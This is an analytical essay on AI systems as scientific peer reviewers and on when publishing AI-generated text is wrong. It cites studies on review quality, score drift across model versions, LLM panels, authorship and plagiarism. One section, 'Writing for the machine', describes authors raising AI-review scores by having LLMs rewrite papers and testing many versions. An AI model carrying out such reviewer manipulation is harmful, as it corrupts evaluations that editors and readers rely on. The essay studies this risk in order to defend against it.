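GPT-5.5 may be biased towards LLM prose. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the LLM's style, and the AI reviews still won. They also won in comparisons between reviews of similar length. The editors' choices also favoured the AI reviews, though ten pairs is a small sample and the 30 judgements are not independent.

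In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) also objects that almost all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM generated the areas for comparison, and that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. The objection about the areas seems the least serious, because the AI reviews also won the overall ranking. The one about the editors matters more, because someone outside the field can easily recognise a clear and thorough review but may not notice that its main criticism is wrong. Erz doesn't dispute that LLMs review well, and he uses them on his own drafts.

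### Better reviews and correct verdicts

A review can win these comparisons without reaching the right decision about a paper. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The experiment therefore didn't properly test either side's verdict.

Suppose a study's control group was so badly chosen that its main result means nothing. One reviewer spends a page explaining this. Another misses it but makes 12 correct suggestions about the tables, the wording and the literature. A judge who compares the reviews in seven areas could well prefer the second, even though an editor deciding whether to publish needs the first. Checking the reviews for incorrect claims wouldn't reveal the problem, because all 12 suggestions are correct.

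A test of verdicts would need papers with known faults, such as planted errors or results that later failed to replicate. King and Worthington note that they didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen to science if journals switched to AI reviewing.

They cite two other comparisons from 2026, which disagree. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were written by humans, and scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results can be right. An LLM might write a review that editors like better while raising a narrower range of points.

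The developers of CMU's Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool, had expert scientists judge each point in a review separately. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is impressive, but far below King and Worthington's study, where AI came out ahead almost every time. The difference could come from the newer model in their study or the stricter method in this one.

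### Does the same paper get the same score?

An LLM can review the same paper many times without remembering its last answer, which makes its consistency easy to test. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had LLMs review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

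Giving the same score ten times in a row is a hard test, though. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently on each run, would pass on only 57% of papers. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Voss argues that even a one-point shift between readings is a basic failure in a reviewer, but most human reviewers would also fail by that standard.

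A one-point difference in score can still decide a borderline paper, but organisers can reduce this noise cheaply by averaging several AI reviews. At AAAI's cost, ten reviews come to less than $10, and their average score would vary much less than a single review's. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

Consistency can even be a bad sign. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had LLMs grade AI agents' attempts at open research problems four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra never let a submission past the test's second hurdle, so its perfect agreement on the later decisions comes partly from failing every submission.

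*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found something similar with 20 models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, where ratings run from 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of 24 ordinary submissions a 2. It also gave a 1 or a 2, both reject ratings, to 16 of 20 papers it didn't recognise that had won awards at major conferences. Scores that vary this little are easy to reproduce but don't help anyone choose between papers.

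### A new model can reverse the verdict

Guo's most worrying result for organisers is that later versions of Claude Opus were much harsher than earlier ones on the same papers. Anthropic released five versions between February and September 2026.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings on the accept side |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
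| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

These figures come from only about two dozen papers, but on 183 randomly chosen submissions the share still fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. Two versions of Gemini showed a similar drop. Re-running Opus 4.6 or 5.5 moved just one paper across the line, so random variation doesn't explain the drop. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't close the gap.

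Much of the change came from the criticisms themselves. After Guo removed the evaluative language, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the papers for 83% of the weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed and 87% of those Opus 4.6 listed, so the newer model was mostly listing more real problems. A reviewer who looks hard enough can find 27 weaknesses in any paper, but deciding which of them matter is a separate skill.

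Earlier models erred in the opposite direction. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted less than 25% of submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. A conference that set a fixed pass mark for AI scores could therefore accept almost every paper or almost none, depending on which model it used that year.

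Rankings are more stable between model versions. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 put papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. On 99 submissions, Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. The gap could be due to chance, but the results suggest that an LLM can predict reviewers' opinions roughly as well as another reviewer can. Guo plans to test the models against ICLR's decisions on 16 December.

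Those decisions will be a fairer test than old ones, which models may remember. Opus 5.5 offered a name for the first author of 27 decided ICLR papers after seeing only their titles, and was right every time. This also means removing authors' names doesn't reliably hide their identities from an LLM.

### A panel made up of LLMs

LLMs differ greatly in their reviewing standards, so organisers might hope that several would balance each other. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four AI reviewers rated 80% to 99% of 150 papers as a weak accept or better, while two others did so for 7% to 17%. According to *Research Analysis*, the highest and lowest of the three AI scores at Agents4Science were at least three points apart on a six-point scale for 49% of papers.

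But LLMs with different standards can still rank papers similarly. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared scores on 60 ICLR papers and found a correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 0.14 between human reviewers. The LLMs' correlations with human reviewers were 0.26 and 0.12. Both LLMs' scores evidently reflect something that human scores don't. The scores don't show whether this is an insight or a bias, and if it is a bias, averaging in more LLMs won't remove it.

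Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports a larger test by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six conferences. Together, the eight matched independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their scores converged but did not move closer to the human ratings.

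The eight reviews also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. It is normal for a reviewer to miss many of another reviewer's criticisms. At NeurIPS 2021, a second human panel raised only about a third of a reviewer's points, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

Wei and colleagues then asked nine AI systems to make the final decision. All nine went against the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them. It shows that replacing the reviewers would change some outcomes, but not whether the new outcomes would be better.

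### Writing for the machine

Once authors know that an LLM will review their papers, they can tailor their writing to it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having another LLM rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Authors can also cater to a human reviewer's tastes, but they can't test 50 versions on him before submitting, as they can with an AI reviewer, especially if the conference names the model.

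Hullman expects subtler damage even if nobody cheats. After many published findings failed to replicate, psychologists and others began to reward visible signs of rigour, and some authors concentrated on displaying those signs and neglected theory and exploratory work. An AI reviewer that rewards a fixed set of features could have the same effect on every paper at once.

Organisers can test an AI reviewer against known forms of manipulation before they use it, and leaving scores out of AI reviews gives authors less to manipulate. AAAI and AISTATS also have human reviewers, a safeguard that is missing when a conference rejects papers on AI scores alone.

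### When one model writes and reviews

If the same LLM helps write a paper and then reviews it, the obvious danger is favouritism, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and at first seemed to find a systematic difference in how LLM-assisted reviews treated LLM-assisted papers. Even without favouritism, LLM-assisted reviews will seem to favour LLM-assisted papers if those papers are weaker on average and the reviews are more lenient towards weak papers.

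*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no sign that AI judges preferred reviews by models from their own family, but notes that its test couldn't detect a preference shared by all the judges. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Opus 5.5 gave its own projects scores seven percentage points lower than other models gave them. Opus 5.5 was one of the harshest graders overall, so this gap doesn't necessarily show a bias against its own work.

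Shared blind spots are a bigger problem than favouritism, and they can occur even if the model doesn't recognise its own writing. AAAI's system found 64% of the planted errors. Suppose an author runs the same system before submitting and corrects everything it finds, leaving 36% of the errors. If the conference then uses that system and it misses the same errors again, the official review finds none of them. An equally good reviewer that missed errors independently would find 64% of the remainder, leaving 13% of the original errors. The real result would lie between the two, because an LLM doesn't miss exactly the same errors every time.

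The official review would then look reassuring because the author had already dealt with the problems it could find. The AI Scientist works this way on a small scale, since an LLM scores its manuscripts before anyone else reads them.

King and Worthington's proposal for journals has the same problem. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish an official prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would also get a second AI review, using a secret prompt, and would bring in people for the hard cases. A secret prompt makes the second review harder to prepare for, but if the same model writes both reviews, it may still miss the same problems. Using another developer's model should help, though the correlation between GPT and Claude suggests that it won't help as much as adding a person. Editors also need some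 way to recognise hard cases, and a paper will look easy if both LLMs missed its error.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, would instead have machines verify the experimental record, partly by re-running the analysis, while people read a short brief and decide whether the research was worth doing. A paper would have to pass both tests. Re-running an analysis is a good way to address shared blind spots, because the numbers come out the same whichever LLM wrote the paper. But it covers only the calculations that authors chose to include, so somebody still has to ask whether those were the right ones.

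## When it is wrong to publish AI-generated scientific text

Under Kostakos's plan, it would hardly matter who or what wrote a paper, because reviewers would never read most of its prose. Many researchers do care, though they object much less to AI help with language than to AI help with content. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics. More than 90% accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions, but respondents were more divided about generated text. In the *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), astronomers also strongly supported help with language but showed little support for AI-generated scientific content.

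A survey can't settle whether publishing generated text is wrong. The main arguments for limiting it concern who checks the text, who is responsible for it, whose ideas it contains and whether anyone understands it.

### Leaving the checking to others

It is wrong to submit AI-generated scientific text without checking it. Readers can rely on a scientific text only if somebody has checked it, so an author who doesn't do this leaves the work to reviewers and readers, most of them unpaid. This is unfair to them because checking is the author's own work, and the author could have done it more easily, having seen the experiments or worked on the problem.

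The NeurIPS position paper chairs add that AI prose is often slick but can stray far from what the authors meant. Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, passes on a colleague's rule of thumb that writers shouldn't ask readers to engage with something that took far less time to write than to read. This would rule out a lot of careless papers, but writing time is only a rough guide to care, and readers have no grounds for complaint if an author generates a paper in ten minutes and then spends three days checking it.

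This is an argument against unchecked work, whoever or whatever wrote it. Someone who copies an old methods section into a new paper without rereading it does the same wrong. The NeurIPS chairs complain, as described earlier, that readers can't tell whether an author has checked the text. That is a good reason for a venue to ask for evidence of checking, and perhaps to ban AI prose if it can't get any. But it doesn't show that a careful author who uses AI harms anyone. If she breaks a ban she agreed to follow, she does wrong by breaking her word.

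### Answering for text that someone else wrote

Every published claim needs a person who can explain it, defend it and correct it if it turns out to be false. An LLM can't take on that duty. If the person who submits the text can't either, a venue shouldn't publish it.

The weak assumption is that people can't answer for text they didn't write. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary professors. Smith gives a postdoc called Charlie a thesis, a rough structure and some references. She criticises his draft, checks the revised version and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same with an LLM, also called Charlie.

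Smith meets all four authorship criteria that medical journals commonly use. She helped design the work, revised it critically, approved the final version and accepted accountability for it. Jones did the same, so if Smith is an author, Jones is too. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that venues must either accept this or change the criteria, and changing them would probably disqualify many human researchers as authors. They don't claim that writing papers this way is a good idea.

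The comparison is convincing, but Smith has one advantage. If a reader finds a strange step in her paper, the postdoc can explain why he took it, and he has a reputation to protect. Jones has no postdoc to rely on, so she has to check her draft more thoroughly than Smith does to give readers the same assurance.

Levy (2024) points out in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that in large medical studies, often nobody can vouch for the whole paper. He sees three options. Journals could stop requiring accountability, in which case some AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly, which would strip many people of authorship. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would change current practice the least.

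Mirończuk develops the last option, arguing that contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of the paper but need not be able to produce the result from scratch. For example, an author can safely use an LLM to collect possible references if she then assesses each source herself. If she uses the LLM to select the credible sources, she needs her own reasons for accepting its selection.

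Together, the authors still have to take responsibility for the whole paper. If one answers for the data and another for the statistics, someone also has to answer for the discussion an LLM wrote. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) reports on a panel of editors. One of them, Xie, recalled a submission with an AI-generated design and simulation. Its authors had disclosed this, and the work looked complete, but it lacked depth. The panel's main test was whether authors understood the work and took responsibility for it, not how much of the text an LLM had generated. By that test, Jones may publish her paper, but nobody should publish a paper they can't explain, even if they wrote every word themselves.

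### Using ideas without knowing whose they are

Authors should credit the people whose ideas they use. An LLM can reproduce an idea from its training data without naming the source, and the user usually can't tell when this happens. Someone who publishes the output as original therefore risks taking credit for another person's work.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) uses the term "automated plagiarism" for using an LLM to produce a known result and presenting it as new, because this can happen without anyone intending it. In Mossel's example, a sincere author asks the LLM whether a result is already known, is told that a search did not find it, and announces that the result is new. The earlier work may be in another language or use different terms, and she can't search the training data to check.

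In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for similarities with existing work in 50 LLM-generated research documents, rather than rate how original the documents seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased existing research or borrowed significantly from it. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. None of the 12 documents credited its source, and plagiarism software did not catch them.

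That is a worrying rate, though it comes from documents written by early 2025. To show that LLMs borrow more than people do, experts would also have to search human research proposals just as hard. People forget where they got their ideas too, and some leave out a source on purpose.

Better citation could fix much of the problem. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, tells authors who use AI to actively try to find and credit their sources, and to say so in the paper if they can't do this satisfactorily. LLMs may help with the search. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who had adopted LLMs were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average. But an author can cite 60 relevant papers and still leave out the one that her LLM's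 central idea came from.

Mossel also suggests waiting longer before releasing new research, so that AI developers can't train on it immediately. The benefit doesn't seem worth the delay, because human researchers would have to wait as well.

The argument about credit mainly concerns the source of the ideas, not the prose. A researcher who takes an idea from an LLM owes the same credit if she writes it up in her own words, and her rewriting may make the source harder to recognise. If the ideas are hers and the LLM only wrote them up, there is much less to worry about. Mossel himself discloses that he used Claude and Gemini in writing his paper.

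### Results that nobody understands

Research is partly meant to help people understand the world. A paper that no human understands does not do that, even if it is correct. If journals fill up with such papers, people may no longer be able to explain and challenge the results they depend on.

Many researchers share this view of what research is for. The ICLR 2027 chairs write that research "ultimately serves human understanding", and the mathematician Peter Scholze, quoted by Universiteit Leiden (2026), says the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics. Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni make the most careful case. They assume that AI is already better than people at the main tasks of science, so their argument doesn't depend on flaws that developers may soon fix. They value understanding for its own sake, and because people need it to notice and correct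 failures and to decide together how to use scientific discoveries.

However, people can benefit from a result without understanding it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, but want papers to separate "verified" findings, which somebody has checked by accepted methods, from "understood" ones, which people can also explain, defend and contest. A paper reporting a result found by AI would state whether any human can explain why it holds. If nobody can, the result could still be published, but later papers relying on it would have to repeat the warning.

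Hogg worries instead that astrophysics would die out as a human activity if LLMs did nearly all of the work. He claims that astrophysicists are in the field because they want to do the work, not to find out the answers, since anyone who only wanted answers could earn more elsewhere and pay other people to find them. Doing the work is also how students become astrophysicists.

*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) replies that Hogg confuses doing science with writing papers, and that astrophysicists can specialise in the science if AI takes over the writing. This is a fair defence of researchers who hand over only their prose, but systems such as the AI Scientist also choose ideas and run experiments, so some of the science can be automated too. Still, Hogg's worry is a better reason to make students do their own research than to reject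 a particular paper, which may be useful even if its author learned little from it.

### Judging papers only by their quality

The AI researcher Yuntian Deng argues that venues should judge papers by their quality. A bad paper doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a drug works or a theorem is true, even if a person wrote it, and that reader loses something if a venue rejects a good paper because an LLM wrote it. This approach is simple and fair to individual papers. It also avoids the need to enforce a ban on AI-written papers. Hogg expects enforcement to be either impossible or very time-consuming for researchers. He also objects that a ban would violate academic freedom and stop people from using a faster method that their funders might reasonably expect them to use.

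Conferences already accept AI-written code, and few people think an experiment is worthless because an LLM wrote the program. It seems inconsistent to be stricter about the paragraph that describes the program.

One relevant difference is that authors can run code and test it on cases with known answers, but they can't test prose this way. Code can still run without errors and be wrong, as the overlapping test data in the AI Scientist's paper showed, and reviewers seldom inspect it. Treating code and prose consistently could therefore equally mean checking code more strictly or letting AI prose through.

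The main problem with relying on quality alone is that reviewers have to judge it. Their time is scarce and their verdicts are noisy, so a venue can't allow unlimited submissions and trust them to pick out the good papers. It needs some limit on what they receive, but that limit can apply regardless of who wrote the text, as the submission caps at ICLR and TMLR do.

### Who gains from writing help, and who loses from a ban

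A ban on AI prose hurts some authors much more than others. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues described earlier, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increase in output after adopting LLMs. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) similarly found that the productivity gap between English-speaking and other countries was clearest among researchers whose AI use had barely grown, and that it narrowed as use rose. This correlation doesn't prove that LLMs narrowed the gap.

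Not every disadvantaged group gains more from generative AI. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) cites one study in which it helped early-career social scientists most, and another, of preprints on SSRN, in which men's productivity rose more than women's. Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that once good prose stops being a sign of good work, editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt many of the researchers whom LLMs had helped.

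The best-known objection to enforcing a ban is that detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language as AI-generated. The objection comes largely from a 2023 experiment, described in *BAID* (2025), in which detectors misclassified more than half of a set of human-written essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Many detectors at the time relied on predictable wording, which people with smaller vocabularies tend to use more.

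The result doesn't apply to every language or detector. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. Park and colleagues point out that most earlier comparisons used different groups of writers, so differences in subject or style could explain part of the gap. In the tests described earlier, Pangram made very few mistakes on old academic abstracts.

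A ban on AI-generated text would be unfair even with a perfect detector. The detector would correctly flag an author who thinks in Korean and has an LLM heavily rework her English, which is help that a native speaker rarely needs. Skilled users would also find a ban easier to evade. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* describes an audit in which Pangram caught all 297 passages that an LLM wrote from basic prompts, but missed 30 of 297 when the LLM had to imitate a particular author.

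Fairness to researchers who aren't native English speakers requires letting them use an LLM to translate or heavily edit text they have already written, but it doesn't require letting the LLM supply the argument, because working in a second language doesn't make it harder to have ideas.

### Why position papers may need a stricter rule

| Type of paper | Where the contribution lies | What a reader can check | A sensible rule for AI prose |
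|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The statement and its proof | Every step, sometimes by machine | Allow it, if the authors say whether they can explain the proof |
| Experiment | The design, data and findings | The calculations, if the authors share data and code | Allow it, if an author has checked each claim against the results |
| Position paper | The argument | The reasoning, but not whether the authors believe it | Require a human-written argument, but allow editing and translation |

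A theorem paper's proof is valid or invalid regardless of how well the introduction is written, and an author describing an experiment can check each sentence against her data. A position paper has nothing similar to check the text against. If an LLM changes "conferences could" to "conferences must", or adds a persuasive-sounding reason, it has changed the contribution itself. Heidari and Mohseni accept that fields such as philosophy, where argument and prose are inseparable, may reasonably restrict AI writing for this reason. The NeurIPS chairs similarly think AI-written prose offers little benefit in argumentative work.

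A critic could argue instead that a venue should worry more about who wrote up an experiment than about who wrote a position paper. A position paper puts all its reasoning on the page, so readers can judge it without trusting anyone, but they have to trust an experimenter about what happened in the laboratory.

That objection would be strong if a position paper were only a set of reasons, but readers also take it as evidence that informed people hold a view after thinking about it. An LLM can write a fluent case for either side of almost any question, so readers would learn little about what researchers believe from a track that published 40 such cases. The stricter rule is therefore reasonable, even though AI arguments are not always bad. It should explicitly protect an author who writes the whole argument in another language and has an LLM translate it, which the 2026 track's rule did not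 do.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI system finds a 900-page proof that no human fully understands. Lean accepts the proof, and a mathematician confirms that the formal statement means what the paper claims, but she can't explain why the theorem is true.

Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem when Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Some asked whether the result was a proof or only a demonstration that the theorem was true. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. The 900-page proof may have no strategy that anyone recognises.

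It still isn't wrong to publish a verified proof that nobody follows. Reviewers don't have to check the steps, and the mathematician can take responsibility for the statement and the verification, as long as she doesn't claim more than that. Crediting earlier work is harder, because nobody can recognise a borrowed idea in an argument that nobody follows. She should admit this in the paper, as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* recommends. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments. Making that an absolute condition would keep a true and possibly useful theorem out of the journals, so a clear label seems better while people work on an explanation.

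**Correct but trivial papers, produced in bulk.** Someone uses an AI system to write 500 papers, each reporting a small, correct and previously unknown fact. He checks them all and can defend every line. Each paper does little harm by itself, and if he had submitted only one, a reviewer would simply have rejected it.

All 500 papers would need 2,000 reviews at four each, which would take 4,000 hours at two hours per review. Judging the papers by quality would lead to the right verdict on each, but only after reviewers had put in those hours. Publishing them would create more work. Hogg argues that researchers have a duty to cite relevant work and can't cite what they don't trust, so a large increase in papers leaves everyone in the field with more to read and verify. He estimates that LLMs could eventually produce papers up to a billion times as fast as one person, though he admits there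 may not be enough good ideas for that.

Submitting 500 trivial AI-generated papers, each reporting one fact, is wrong because of the demand on other people's attention. The author could instead post all 500 facts as one searchable dataset and submit a single paper about any pattern in them. It would be equally wrong to submit 500 trivial papers written by hand, but hardly anyone could write that many.

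A researcher runs careful experiments, has an LLM write the paper and only skims it before submitting. Every sentence happens to be correct.

A researcher who publishes an LLM-written paper without knowing whether it is correct has done something wrong, even if it turns out to be correct. Suppose the paper makes 100 factual claims and the LLM gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that the whole paper is correct is only 37%. At 99.9% per claim, the chance is 90%, which is much better but still a careless risk to other people's work. She can probably defend her results under questioning, but perhaps not the LLM's explanation of them or its account of earlier research.

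If editors learned after publication that an author hadn't properly checked her AI-generated text, but the paper was sound, retracting it would deprive readers of a sound paper because of her carelessness. The editors could instead ask her to check it properly and add a note. It would be fair to treat her more harshly if she had signed a statement that she had verified the text.

### Would separate venues help?

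A venue for AI-written work, such as Agents4Science, avoids testing AI systems on unsuspecting reviewers, but it is a much less promising way to protect ordinary conferences. In the discussion thread *Where we're at*, Daniele Loiacono argues that it makes little sense to divide papers into "human-written" and "AI-generated" because the boundary between them is blurring. Sorting papers by who wrote the prose would also group the wrong ones together. A researcher who ran her own experiments and had an LLM write them up would go to the same venue as a company whose system did everything, while a mathematician who wrote up an AI system's proof by hand would stay at the ordinary venue.

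Separating papers by who did the research would make more sense, but authors would have to declare it honestly. Those who want a job or a grant will prefer the venue that employers respect, and the least honest will be the most willing to submit there even if an AI did the research. The new venue would also need its own expert reviewers, unless it relied mostly on LLMs.

*AICID* (2026) proposes labels instead. Each AI author would have a permanent identifier linked to the person or organisation operating it, so databases could show which papers came from AI systems and who was responsible for them. AI and human papers could then appear in the same venue, and readers could decide how much the label matters. Most publishers don't allow AI systems as authors, so they would have to record the identifier somewhere other than the author list. Labels are no better than separate venues at catching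 concealment, because a dishonest author could leave the identifier out, but they don't force an honest author to choose a less respected venue.

Separate outlets make the most sense for results that don't need a panel, such as large collections of machine-checked theorems. A public archive could run the proof checker on every entry, record who submitted it and mark which results somebody can explain. Mathematicians who found an important result there could then write a journal paper about it.
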